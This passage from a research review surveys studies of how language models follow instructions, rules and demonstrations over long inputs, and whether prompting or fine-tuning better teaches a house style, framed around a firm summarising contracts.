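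Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, compared distance and length more directly. They invented 100 users, each with ten preferences about things such as food, and hid the conversations that revealed these preferences among unrelated ones. At the end, the user asked an open question, and an LLM judge scored the answer from 1 to 5 for awareness of the relevant preference, fit with it, and general quality. As the history grew from 2,000 to 142,000 tokens, scores for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini clearly fell. Scores for five other models changed less, apparently because those models seldom acted on the preference when answering open questions, even when the history was short.

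In one comparison, Guo and colleagues kept the total at 142,000 tokens but moved 105,000 tokens of filler from between the user's own conversations to after them, and scores fell further. The extra distance to the question evidently mattered more than having the conversations closer together, which should have helped the model combine hints from them. Each score comes from a single run, so this supports the direction of the effect better than its size.

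Most models did well when Guo and colleagues had them choose from four answers instead of answering an open question, probably because the right answer often looks different from the other three. A multiple-choice test can therefore make a model seem to follow preferences that it would ignore when writing freely.

### Rules that a model remembers and still breaks

A model that ignores a distant rule may have failed to find it, or may have found it and failed to apply it. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) separated these cases using conversations of up to 12 turns, each containing one lasting rule. At the moment of the test, Zhu and Yuan made two copies of each conversation. The user asked the next question in one copy and asked the model to list its active instructions in the other.

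Seven models gave 875 answers, of which 79 failed. In 70 of those 79 cases (88.6%), the model stated the rule correctly in the other copy. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 47 of the failures, but the proportion is similar without it (27 of 32). A more serious problem is that an answer counted as a failure if it either broke the rule or handled the question badly, so some of the 70 failed answers may have obeyed the rule.

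A follow-up avoids both problems. Zhu and Yuan left Gemini out, had a program check the rule alone, and extended the conversations to 50 turns. At turn 50, the other six models broke the rule in 7 of 72 cases but could still state it in all seven. Five of the seven failures involved counting something in the answer. This is a small sample, but it suggests that a larger context window or better search would not have helped, since the models already had the rule. The firm's 300-word limit may fail in the same way, because it also requires counting.

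### Repeating the rule

The simplest remedy for distance is to repeat the rule near the end of the input. In *MMMT-IF* (2024), users asked questions about images over 20 turns and added up to six rules on the form of the answers along the way. The average share of rules that Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed fell from 81% at the first turn to 64% at the last. Repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised adherence by 22.3 points on average. Part of this gain may come from collecting scattered rules in one place, which the firm's rulebook already does. Mittal (2026), as summarised by Kutomanov, found that repeating accumulated instructions at the end of the prompt often brought adherence to all of them back to 90–100%.

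A less specific reminder can also work. Guo and colleagues added one sentence telling the model to review the user's past preferences. For the GPT-5 models at 142,000 tokens, this worked about as well as giving three example answers with their reasoning, or searching the history and supplying the five most relevant turns. At 247,000 tokens, the search worked best. With a general reminder, the model must still find the preference itself, which seems to become the difficult part at such lengths.

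Zhu and Yuan tested a stronger version that put the current rule before every turn, restated it in a form that a program could check, and let the model retry up to twice after a violation. At turn 12, this raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 88% to 96% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 54% to 78%. They attributed 62% of the improvement to the repetition alone, which increased token use by about 13%.

Reminders may also be out of date. Zhu and Yuan had users withdraw or change a rule, then kept reminding the models of the old version. The models obeyed the old rule in 26 of 35 cases, compared with only once without the reminders. A firm that changes its house style needs to update every place where the prompt states it.

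For a single contract, repeating a 200-token instruction right next to the summary adds only half a percent to the input. This addresses the distance between the instruction and the summary, but it does little about the effects of length, because the contract is as long as before.

### The number of rules

Eliav's other experiment kept the input short and varied only the rules. Each model wrote brief essays that had to follow between 10 and 160 rules. Five rules were always the same: a range for the word count, a number of paragraphs, a fixed first word, a fixed closing sentence and no exclamation marks. The others required or banned particular words, and a program checked them all. The table gives the percentage of essays that met every rule, based on 160 essays for each combination of model and number of rules.

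| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

At 120 and 160 rules no model produced a single perfect essay.

Some of this decline would occur even if the model followed each rule equally well, because an essay fails if it breaks any rule. Claude Sonnet 5 met all of ten rules 93.8% of the time. If 80 rules were like eight independent sets of ten, it would meet all of them $0.938^8$, or about 60%, of the time. It never met all 80, so it must have become worse at following individual rules as their number grew. The 60% estimate is, if anything, too low, because half of the first ten rules were structural, which are harder, and every added rule concerned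 a single word.

Rules can also conflict with each other. The firm's rules do so when a contract has more deadlines than a 300-word summary can hold. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) developed a score to measure such conflicts and found that they account for an important part of the decline in adherence as developers add instructions. Adding a step after the model has written its answer improved adherence by up to 7 points with two instructions and up to 4 points with ten.

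Models can fail to follow instructions even when none of them conflict. Kutomanov designed equally simple rules that can't conflict. Each replaces one word with another in a meaningless text, and a program can determine the right word at every position. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, could handle about 37 or 38 of these rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, the number fell to 18 or 19. Mistakes became more likely both with more rules and with more occasions to apply them.

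The largest test of this kind is IFScale, from *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025). A model has to write a business report that includes up to 500 given keywords. When given all 500, the best of the 20 models included 68% of them. Kutomanov summarises the different ways the models declined as keywords were added. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which work through a problem at length before answering, were almost flawless up to a certain number and then deteriorated quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily, and GPT-4o dropped early. With 150 to 200 keywords, models missed those near the end of the list noticeably more often than those near the beginning.

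Keyword rules are among the easiest to follow. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o, given one rule at a time, succeeded 98% of the time at including keywords and 100% at adding a title, but 73% at writing a set number of sentences and 62% at writing a specific number of characters. Keyword tests are therefore likely to overestimate how well a model keeps to a set length. According to Kutomanov, the same study found that an LLM judge passed 65.7% of answers to prompts with ten instructions, while a program passed only 21.3%.

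Real instructions are longer and more varied. *AGENTIF* (2025) uses instructions from working AI agents, with requirements on format, content, style and tool use. Some requirements apply only under certain conditions. Models generally followed the instructions less well as they grew longer and contained more requirements, and even the best model fully satisfied fewer than 30% of them. The paper recommends avoiding very long instructions and dividing the task into parts with shorter ones. Eliav similarly recommends redesigning a prompt, instead of polishing it, once it reaches around 40 rules.

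Models also follow rules less reliably when the task is harder. Mittal combined rules about form with increasingly difficult tasks, up to retelling a long text, and adherence fell by 2% to 21%. It fell most for rules about the end of the answer and hardly at all for prohibitions. If this carries over to contracts, a model should follow "no legal Latin" more reliably than a rule about the closing line.

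### Wording, format and placement

Early instruction-tuned models could be very sensitive to trivial features of a prompt. Eliav recounts that when Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2024) changed only spacing, separators and capital letters, accuracy changed by up to 76 points for some models. In the same year, He, Rungta and colleagues compared several prompt formats on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found that no format was best in every case and that GPT-4 was less sensitive to format than GPT-3.5.

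In Eliav's tests of 2026 models, the format of the instructions mostly had less effect. Eliav presented the essay rules as plain lines, Markdown (a simple notation for headings and bullet points), running prose or a table. For four of the five models, the difference between Markdown and plain text was small or kept changing direction as the number of rules grew. Qwen 35B did better with plain text, by 4.8 points at 160 rules. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the exception to the generally small effects. With 40 rules in prose, its adherence was 18.1 points lower than with plain lines, and many of its responses contained fragments of hidden reasoning where the essay should have been.

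The format of the long input also matters, at least near a model's limit. When the fictional reference book filled 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 recalled 38% of the facts from plain text and 82% to 87% from the other three formats. At 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 5 did best with plain text. These results don't favor one format overall, so it is worth testing formats with the model that will do the work.

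Eliav's experiment compared placing rules in the system prompt with placing them in the user's message. At 160 rules, moving them to the user's message raised Claude Haiku's adherence by 6.6 points, lowered Gemini's by 8.7, and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. Since the prompt contained no long document, the experiment doesn't show whether the firm should put its rules before or after the contract. The evidence on repetition favours putting them after the contract, or both before and after it. Similarly, Liu and colleagues had shown earlier in *Lost in the Middle* that models used facts best when those facts were at the very beginning or end of a long input.

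The effect of wording is harder to assess, because it looks small in average scores but larger under stricter scoring. Zhu and Yuan wrote three new versions of 50 rules, and each model's average score moved by less than 4 points. Dong and colleagues, as reported by Kutomanov, gave models close variants of the same task and credited a task only if the model succeeded on every variant. Scores were up to 61.8% lower than under the usual way of counting, and 18.3% lower even for GPT-5, the most robust model they tested.

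Both results can be true, because a new wording may turn some successes into failures and some failures into successes, leaving the average almost unchanged. Requiring success on every variant also penalises ordinary randomness. A model that succeeds 95% of the time regardless of wording will pass four independent attempts in a row only 81% of the time. The 18.3% for GPT-5 is therefore better evidence of unreliability on a given task than of sensitivity to wording. The distinction may not matter much to the firm, because either way a good result on one contract is weak evidence about the next.

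### Long outputs

A long output also puts distance between the model and its instructions, because everything it has already written comes between the prompt and the next sentence. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models from 2024 and 2025 for texts of 5 to 500 sections and ran each request five times. The models failed in about half of the cases with up to 50 sections, and all of them failed beyond 50. They stopped early or jumped from one of the first sections to the last. LongWriter-8B, a model trained specifically for long texts, wrote 6,320 words on average when asked for 100 sections, with a standard deviation of 2,866 words between runs of the same prompt.

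He and colleagues also tracked how much attention two small models gave to the requirements in the prompt. It rose briefly at the start of each new section, as if the model were using them to determine what came next. In one model, attention then fell almost to zero and the text degenerated into repetition. In the other, attention spiked unusually high just before the model skipped ahead. The researchers treat this as a correlation and leave open whether the loss of attention causes the failure. The firm's summaries are short enough to avoid this problem, but a firm that wanted a 50-part commentary on each contract would run into it.

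### What the tests measure and what newer models do better

Most of these experiments test things that a program can check, and only a few involve style.

| Test | What the model has to get right | What makes the prompt long or difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Facts, sums and code | Up to 30,000 tokens of filler |
| Eliav, reference book | Single facts | Up to 512,000 tokens of text |
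| Eliav, essay | Words, counts and layout | Up to 160 rules |
| Jaroslawicz and colleagues | Keywords | Up to 500 rules |
| *MMMT-IF* | Form of the answer | 20 turns with images |
| Zhu and Yuan | Numbers, format, persona, facts and conditional rules | Up to 50 turns |
| *AGENTIF* | Format, content, style and use of tools | Long instructions |
| Canaverde and colleagues | Style, language, format and numbers | 50 turns |
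| Guo and colleagues | Preferences about content | Up to 247,000 tokens of conversation |

None of these tests combines a house style, a single 100-page document and a short summary. The test by Canaverde and colleagues comes closest on style, but its users ask brief questions. Guo and colleagues, like the earlier benchmark PrefEval, test whether the model recommends the right thing, which it could do in any style. The firm would have to estimate how reliably the model follows its house style from a sample of its own contracts.

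Newer models have clearly improved on the simpler demands. In 2026, the software company Arize reran the keyword test from *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* and found a roughly tenfold improvement in about a year, which it reported in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. In Eliav's reference book, lookup was nearly perfect up to 64,000 tokens. Newer models also follow rules for longer in conversation. Six of the seven models Zhu and Yuan tested scored above 90% over 12 turns, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash didn't fail once in 125 attempts. In a small extension to 50 turns, DeepSeek-v4-Flash still scored 95%, although GPT-5.4 fell from 96% to 82.5%.

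In these tests, models still struggle with many rules at once, rules that require counting, and preferences that the user only hints at. Arize's result is compatible with Eliav's scores of zero at 80 rules. A model with a 98% chance of following each rule, independently of the others, would follow all 80 only about 20% of the time, and some of Eliav's rules were harder than keyword rules. It is unclear how much of the progress comes from reasoning, because the compared models also differ in size, age and training. None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, so the current limits may be higher.

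### What the operator cannot guarantee

Writing a rule into a prompt influences a model's behavior but doesn't guarantee that the model will comply. According to Elder and colleagues, the common habit of adding another instruction when a model misbehaves gives developers little assurance that the model will follow it. The new instruction may even make the model less likely to follow the old ones. Asking the model whether it has understood a rule doesn't ensure compliance either, since Zhu and Yuan's models could usually state the rule they were breaking.

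Firmer control has to come from outside the prompt. A program can count the words in each summary, look for a date in the first sentence and send failures back for another attempt. He and colleagues changed the model's output probabilities directly so that it could not end the text before reaching the last section. With this method, a small model wrote 15,651 words on average, compared with 6,320 for LongWriter-8B. Both approaches need a rule that a program can check, so neither can enforce "plain English that our readers like". For that part of its house style, the firm can only sample summaries and have editors or an LLM judge read them.

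## What examples in the prompt teach and where they stop helping

The firm's editors can probably recognise the plain English their readers like more easily than they can define it. Demonstrations help here because they can show a style that nobody has managed to write down as rules. In most experiments, a few demonstrations teach the form of a good answer quite well, and further ones help mainly when the task has many separate cases to learn. Nearly all of these experiments used short inputs.

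### URIAL: three examples for a base model

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tried to make base models behave like assistants using only a prompt. Their method, URIAL, puts the same 1,011 tokens before every request, with a general description of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant followed by three questions with answers. They wrote the answers in ChatGPT's style. Each one restates the question in a friendly way, uses a numbered list where that suits the question, and ends with a short summary.

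The test of URIAL used 1,000 requests, and OpenAI's models scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities such as helpfulness, depth and safety. The base model Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 without examples, 3.18 with plainly written examples and 4.33 with URIAL. The chat version, trained with SFT and reinforcement learning, averaged 4.47. With Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B, URIAL scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned versions (4.63 to 4.44, and 4.74 to 4.67). Eight examples did about as well as three, though for Llama-2-7B they made the answers safer but a little less helpful and less deep.

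### Is alignment mostly a matter of style?

To explain why so little text has such a large effect, Lin and colleagues compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B with its base model. They had the chat model write an answer, then checked how the base model ranked each chosen token given the same preceding text. The token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Where the models differed, the tokens were mostly words such as "However", "Here" and "Thank", or parts of apologies and refusals. The differences were largest near the start of the answer, and words that carried facts were mostly the same.

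Lin and colleagues see this as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed earlier in 2023. The hypothesis is that a model acquires its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people.

The percentages probably understate the change. At every position, the base model was continuing text written by the chat model, and that text was already steering it. In a 400-token answer, the remaining 7.8% is about 31 tokens, and any one of them could have changed the rest of the base model's own answer.

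Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, had base models write whole answers. With good examples and some hints about content, these answers resembled the trained model's as closely as the trained model's resembled one another. But the hints gave away part of what the answer should contain, so the result is better evidence of what a base model can produce than of what a fixed prompt will get out of it. With only the URIAL prompt, Llama 2 scored 4.34 for helpfulness and 3.46 for depth on open-ended questions, while the chat version scored 4.94 and 4.72. The chat version's answers were twice as long, which may account for some of the difference.

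*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) tries to make the hypothesis precise by defining a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given level of performance on it. A program that uses a pretrained model can perform well, but it often has to be megabytes or even gigabytes long. After the model is trained further, less than a kilobyte can be enough. This is encouraging for the firm, which would start from an instruction-tuned model and so might need very little text to adapt it.

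The hypothesis seems to hold better for style than for other things training improves. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports that when models were fine-tuned on mathematics and multi-step questions, gains in style and formatting levelled off after about 100 examples, but reasoning kept improving with more. Most of the firm's house style is the easier kind of thing to teach, but deciding which of a contract's eight deadlines to include in 300 words is closer to reasoning.

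### A stricter test of URIAL

Zhao and colleagues retested URIAL in 2024 on nine base models, all now old. They used MT-Bench, a set of questions with follow-ups, where GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10. Averaged over both turns, every base model scored lower with URIAL than its official instruction-tuned version did. For Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 6.13 with URIAL and 8.00 for the instruction-tuned version. The table shows six of the nine models.

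| Base model | First turn: URIAL | First turn: trained version | Second turn: URIAL | Second turn: trained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

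URIAL won the first turn only with Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used in their own tests. It did worse on the follow-up questions, probably because each of its three examples ends after one answer.

Some of URIAL's success also came from decoding settings, which control how each token is picked from the model's probabilities. Lin and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which means always picking the most probable token, and added a penalty for repeating earlier tokens. With these settings and no examples, the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The base model did much worse at some other settings, whereas the instruction-tuned version scored about the same at all of them, evidently because training had made good answers so probable that the settings hardly mattered. Anyone comparing a prompt with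 a trained model therefore needs to tune the settings for both.

### What the model takes from an example

When Zhao and colleagues removed URIAL's written rules and kept the examples, scores barely changed. But the rules were general ones about being helpful and honest, and the models were base models, so a specific rule such as "deadlines first" might still help an instruction-tuned model.

They then took the examples apart. In classification, earlier research by Min and colleagues had found that demonstrations with random labels work nearly as well as correct ones. Zhao and colleagues checked whether the same holds for open-ended answers by mismatching questions and answers in several ways. These are the first-turn scores for Llama-3.1-8B:

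| What the demonstrations contained | Three examples | Six examples |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Questions only | 4.48 | 5.10 |
| Answers only | 6.83 | 6.98 |
| Questions with random answers from the same category | 6.26 | 5.49 |
| Questions with random answers from other categories | 3.73 | 4.36 |
| Each answer moved to the next question | 5.69 | 2.13 |
| Correct pairs | 6.95 | 7.81 |

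Mismatched answers lowered scores sharply, and the lowest scores came with six examples. So the model does learn something from how an answer relates to its question. But the answers alone gave most of the benefit of correct pairs with three examples, and about half with six. The six-example comparison is slightly biased against using answers alone, because Zhao and colleagues had picked the three extra examples for how well they worked as correct pairs.

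This could matter a great deal for long inputs, because ten approved summaries without their contracts would take about 5,000 tokens in total, compared with 40,000 for a single full demonstration. The summaries would still show the order, tone and length that readers like, but not how the editors chose what to leave out. The experiment used short questions and base models, so the firm would have to test the idea on its own contracts.

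### How many examples are enough

Lin and colleagues had found no benefit in using more than three examples, but Zhao and colleagues found one using random examples from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 carefully made questions and answers. First-turn scores rose with 3, 10 and 20 examples and then levelled off, with no clear benefit beyond 30. Scores for Llama-3.1-8B fell slightly beyond 100 examples.

Choosing one good example worked as well as adding dozens of random ones. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates as a fourth example for URIAL and kept the best. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's MT-Bench score from 6.95 to 7.61, and two more rounds of selection raised it only to 7.81. Because they selected the examples by MT-Bench score, part of the gain may be specific to that test. On AlpacaEval, the selected examples helped Llama-3.1-8B, but Mistral-7B-v0.2 did slightly worse with one or two of them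 and slightly better with three.

### The same examples in the prompt or in the weights

The official instruction-tuned models had been trained on far more data than fits in a prompt. For a fairer comparison, Zhao and colleagues took the base models and used the same SkillMix examples either as demonstrations in the prompt or for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The prompts contained up to about 50 examples for Mistral-7B-v0.2 and over 200 for Llama-3.1-8B, while SFT could use all 4,000.

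On first turns, prompting and SFT were almost equal for Mistral up to 50 examples, after which SFT kept improving. For Llama, prompting was ahead between 3 and 30 examples, and SFT needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples, about a hundred times as much data, to match the best prompt. If the firm has only a few dozen approved summaries, this result gives it no reason to prefer SFT to prompting on quality alone.

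SFT was clearly better than demonstrations on second turns. Its scores rose with more data, even though every training example had only one turn. Scores with demonstrations fell as their number grew, eventually below those of the base model with no examples. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model copies the style of the examples too closely and treats a follow-up like another opening question.

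Showing the model examples of follow-up turns helps. Adding three two-turn examples to URIAL raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.43, and labelling the single-turn and two-turn examples as separate groups raised it to 6.71, closing roughly half of the gap to the instruction-tuned version's 7.73. Mistral gained less, going from 5.55 to 5.88, or to 6.31 with the labels. Six two-turn examples were no better than three.

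So demonstrations can cover a new situation, but only if someone thinks to include it. If the firm's readers often ask for a shorter version or ask about one clause, the prompt should contain an example of that. All of this evidence comes from base models. Instruction-tuned models behave better to begin with, but examples can also be less effective at changing their behaviour.

### Tasks where hundreds of examples keep helping

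Classification, by contrast, can benefit from more than a thousand demonstrations. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, had models sort short texts into 6 to 151 categories. For a version of Llama 2 with an 80,000-token window, going from 10 to 1,000 demonstrations raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 points, and on some tasks accuracy kept rising past 2,000. The demonstrations averaged 20 to 27 tokens, so about 1,500 would fit in the space of one of the firm's contracts.

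Bertsch and colleagues restricted attention so that each demonstration could attend only to nearby ones, while the question at the end could still attend to all of them. Accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the model mostly looks up demonstrations similar to the question and depends much less on combining the whole set into a general rule.

That would explain why a label mapping needs more examples than a style. The Banking-77 dataset has 77 categories of customer query. If all were equally common, ten random demonstrations would include the right category 12% of the time, and 100 would include it 73% of the time. A house style, by contrast, is mostly the same in every example. Each of the firm's summaries puts deadlines first and writes sums in figures, so the tenth repeats what the first nine have shown. Zhao and colleagues make the related conjecture that a model can infer the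 style of an answer from demonstrations but gets too weak a learning signal to benefit from many of them.

Rare cases within a style behave more like categories. Suppose one contract in 50 has no deadline, and the editors prefer a certain opening for its summary. Ten random examples would include such a contract only 18% of the time. This suggests that the firm should pick examples of the unusual contracts and not worry much about the total number.

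Even in classification, adding more examples eventually stops improving accuracy. Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on Banking-77 levelled off at 50 to 70 demonstrations per category, or about 3,900 to 5,400 in all. The larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct lost accuracy at the largest number they tried. Bertsch and colleagues found that two of the strongest models of 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, levelled off fairly early on the task with 151 categories. Part of these models' improvement came from learning which category names were allowed.

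### Mixed evidence on open-ended tasks

Translation and summarisation are closer to the firm's task, and the results there disagree. Upasani and colleagues found that adding examples improved translation steadily but only slightly. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) reports that open-ended tasks were the ones that kept improving from 4 to 128 examples, and suggests that longer answers contain more to learn from. Bertsch and colleagues found that summaries of chat conversations improved as examples were added, up to at least 250.

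Differences in scoring may explain some of this. Translation and summarisation tests usually measure how closely an output matches a reference text, so a model scores higher when it picks up the dataset's typical wording and length. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores answers for general quality. The firm wants outputs that follow its own conventions, which is more like matching a reference, so it may keep benefiting from examples beyond the plateau at 30.

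*Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) includes one of the few tests in which the demonstrations themselves contain long documents. It tests Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 on 18 datasets, including summaries of scientific papers and government reports. Summaries improved with more examples at first, then got worse. Across tasks, the decline generally began when the prompt filled more than a quarter of the window, and it was especially steep for one-sentence news summaries. When a dataset ran out of examples, the researchers repeated them to fill the space, so repetition may have caused part of the decline. A quarter of GPT-6 Astra's window would hold about six of the firm's contracts with their summaries, although newer models may well tolerate more.

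Careful selection of examples made little difference in these tests. With 64 examples, choosing them by similarity, variety or difficulty beat random choice in fewer than 15% of comparisons. Wrong outputs in up to a quarter of the examples also did little harm, except on harder tasks such as translation into Bemba and Ewe, where the models were weaker to begin with.

Examples can also do harm, mostly on reasoning tasks. In *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025), going from 8 to 400 examples lowered accuracy on the mathematics test MATH500 from 86.3% to 82.3%. Large numbers of examples also led to more answers in the wrong format, which is odd if examples mainly teach format. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) reports a larger drop, from 68.1% to 26.5%, when random demonstrations were replaced with ones retrieved from difficult training problems. This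 was in settings where ordinary demonstrations already did worse than plain step-by-step reasoning. The retrieved demonstrations were much longer and could also distract the model from the problem at hand. For the firm, the equivalent failure would be a summary containing a date or a sum from one of the example contracts.

More examples do help with some reasoning tasks. On planning problems, *Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that Gemini 1.5 Pro kept improving as examples were added, reaching 77% accuracy with 400. Whether more examples help seems to depend on whether the model already knows how to do the task. The cheat-sheet study draws the same conclusion and recommends using many examples for specific tasks that pretraining has not covered well.

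### Which method generalizes better

A firm that adapts a model on supply contracts will eventually use it on a different kind of document, such as a lease. Earlier comparisons of how well prompting and fine-tuning generalize to new cases often used models of different sizes or different amounts of data. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) controlled for both in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* and found that fine-tuned models can generalize well beyond their training data, contrary to a common belief at the time.

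Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) went further in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* by using strings of symbols with no meaning. They generated the strings from artificial grammars they wrote themselves, so no model could have seen the language before. They either fine-tuned each of 18 base models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, on sample strings or put the samples in its prompt. They then tested whether the model gave new correct strings a higher probability than incorrect strings that were one edit away from a correct one. This avoids comparing raw probabilities, which prompting and fine-tuning affect differently. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

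When fine-tuned on enough strings, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, scores ranged from below 0.6 to above 0.75 depending on the model. Given equal numbers of examples, fine-tuning usually scored higher, but prompting came close for Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. Fine-tuning's advantage disappeared when the test switched to a modified grammar, and both methods did well only on the grammar closest to the original. The same grammar was also much harder to learn from a prompt when it was written in tokens that were rare in pretraining.

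Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found that prompting beat fine-tuning on a different kind of test. They invented facts, often about nonsense creatures, gave them to Gemini 1.5 Flash either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, and then asked questions whose answers follow from those facts. For example, a model that has learned "femp are more dangerous than glon" should be able to infer that glon are less dangerous than femp. They also used an existing dataset of fictional celebrities, in which the model learned a name followed by a description and then had to supply the name from the description. It was nearly perfect with the facts in the prompt and close to 0% after fine-tuning. Prompting also did much better on syllogisms, but it barely helped with categories for which the model had seen only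 one fact.

Fine-tuning had done worse than prompting, but it often gave better results once the researchers added inferences to the training examples. To produce these inferences, they had the model read the training set in its prompt and write out what followed from it. The main experiments used one model and nonsense words, and Lampinen and colleagues think more plausible facts might favour prompting even more.

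These results conflict less than they seem, because the tasks differ. When a fact is in the prompt, the model can attend to it and work out its consequences while answering. Fine-tuning makes one particular continuation more probable, and the reverse statement is a different continuation. A grammar or a writing style is a pattern to reproduce many times, and SFT trains this directly. On this account, the firm should expect training to work well for house style and should keep each contract's facts in the prompt, as it would anyway. The studies give no clear answer about leases. Neither method generalized far in the grammar test, and in Zhao and colleagues' test SFT carried over to second turns better than examples did.

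### One person's style from a few samples

Plain demonstrations show a model what good writing looks like, but they don't show what is wrong with its own. Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning*, add this missing half to the prompt. Their method, TICL, starts with a few texts by one author, each paired with the task it answers, and then repeats these steps:

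1. Set one of the texts aside and have the model write its own version, with other samples as demonstrations.
2. Have the model compare its attempt with the real text and explain how the styles differ.
3. If the attempt falls short, add it to the prompt, marked as a failure and accompanied by the explanation.

Finally, the author permanently adopts the prompt that worked best on two further texts. The failed attempts serve the same purpose as rejected outputs in preference tuning, but the model's weights don't change.

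Cho and colleagues tested this on emails and essays by ten students and news articles by ten journalists, using seven texts from each writer to build the prompt. GPT-4o compared each output with either the author's real text or the output of DITTO, and judged which was closer to the author's style. DITTO is an earlier method that fine-tunes a small model, Mistral 7B, by SFT and DPO, using the model's own attempts as rejected outputs. The table gives win rates in percent.

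| Model and prompt | Against DITTO, students | Against DITTO, journalists | Against the author, students | Against the author, journalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain demonstrations | 42.5 | 76.5 | 21.0 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4o, TICL | 53.0 | 82.5 | 31.0 | 28.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, plain demonstrations | 74.0 | 86.5 | 43.5 | 53.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, TICL | 79.5 | 91.5 | 54.5 | 57.0 |

TICL beat DITTO 76.6% of the time on average, but this is weak evidence for prompting over training, because GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet are far more capable than Mistral 7B. Claude beat DITTO easily even with plain demonstrations. Comparing TICL with plain demonstrations on the same model is a fairer measure of what it adds. Against the real author, TICL added 10 or 11 points for the students and 2.5 to 3.5 for the journalists.

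Most of the gain came from the explanations. When they were removed but the failed attempts stayed in the prompt, GPT-4o's win rate against the students fell from 31% to 23.5%, not far above the 21% for plain demonstrations. The full method also made GPT-4o use fewer words like "additionally" and "therefore" and more like "honestly" and "so why". A prompt built with one model worked badly on the other, apparently because the mistakes in the prompt need to come from the model that will use it.

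Prompts that described a style without showing examples did very poorly. Cho and colleagues also tried a method that has the model repeatedly rewrite its own instructions and keeps the best version. The instructions gave sensible advice about rhetorical devices and simple sentences, but the resulting texts never beat the real author's. This is a good reason for the firm to include approved summaries along with its written house rules.

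The win rates depend heavily on the judge. Cho and colleagues chose the authors whose writing GPT-4o could identify most reliably, about 97% of the time, so less distinctive writers might be harder to imitate. Claude's win rates above 50% against the real authors also look suspicious, since nobody can write more like an author than the author does. The judge may have scored texts higher when they exaggerated an author's obvious habits. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) gave models five samples of an author's writing and a summary of what to write, and concluded that they still struggle to imitate everyday authors.

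TICL also needs a capable model. Mistral 7B Instruct and GPT-4o mini tended to imitate the failed attempts instead of avoiding them. TICL was tested on short tasks, and adding attempts and explanations makes the prompt longer. The added length might be manageable with contracts, because the firm could leave the old contracts out of the final prompt and include only the approved summaries, the failed ones and the explanations. Ten such sets would probably be less than half as long as a single contract.

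## Fine-tuning a model to keep to preferences on long inputs

A model may overlook a preference stated in a long prompt, so another option is to train it to act on preferences without being reminded. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tests prompting, retrieval and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on its own long-input benchmark, PrefEval.

### A preference stated long before the question

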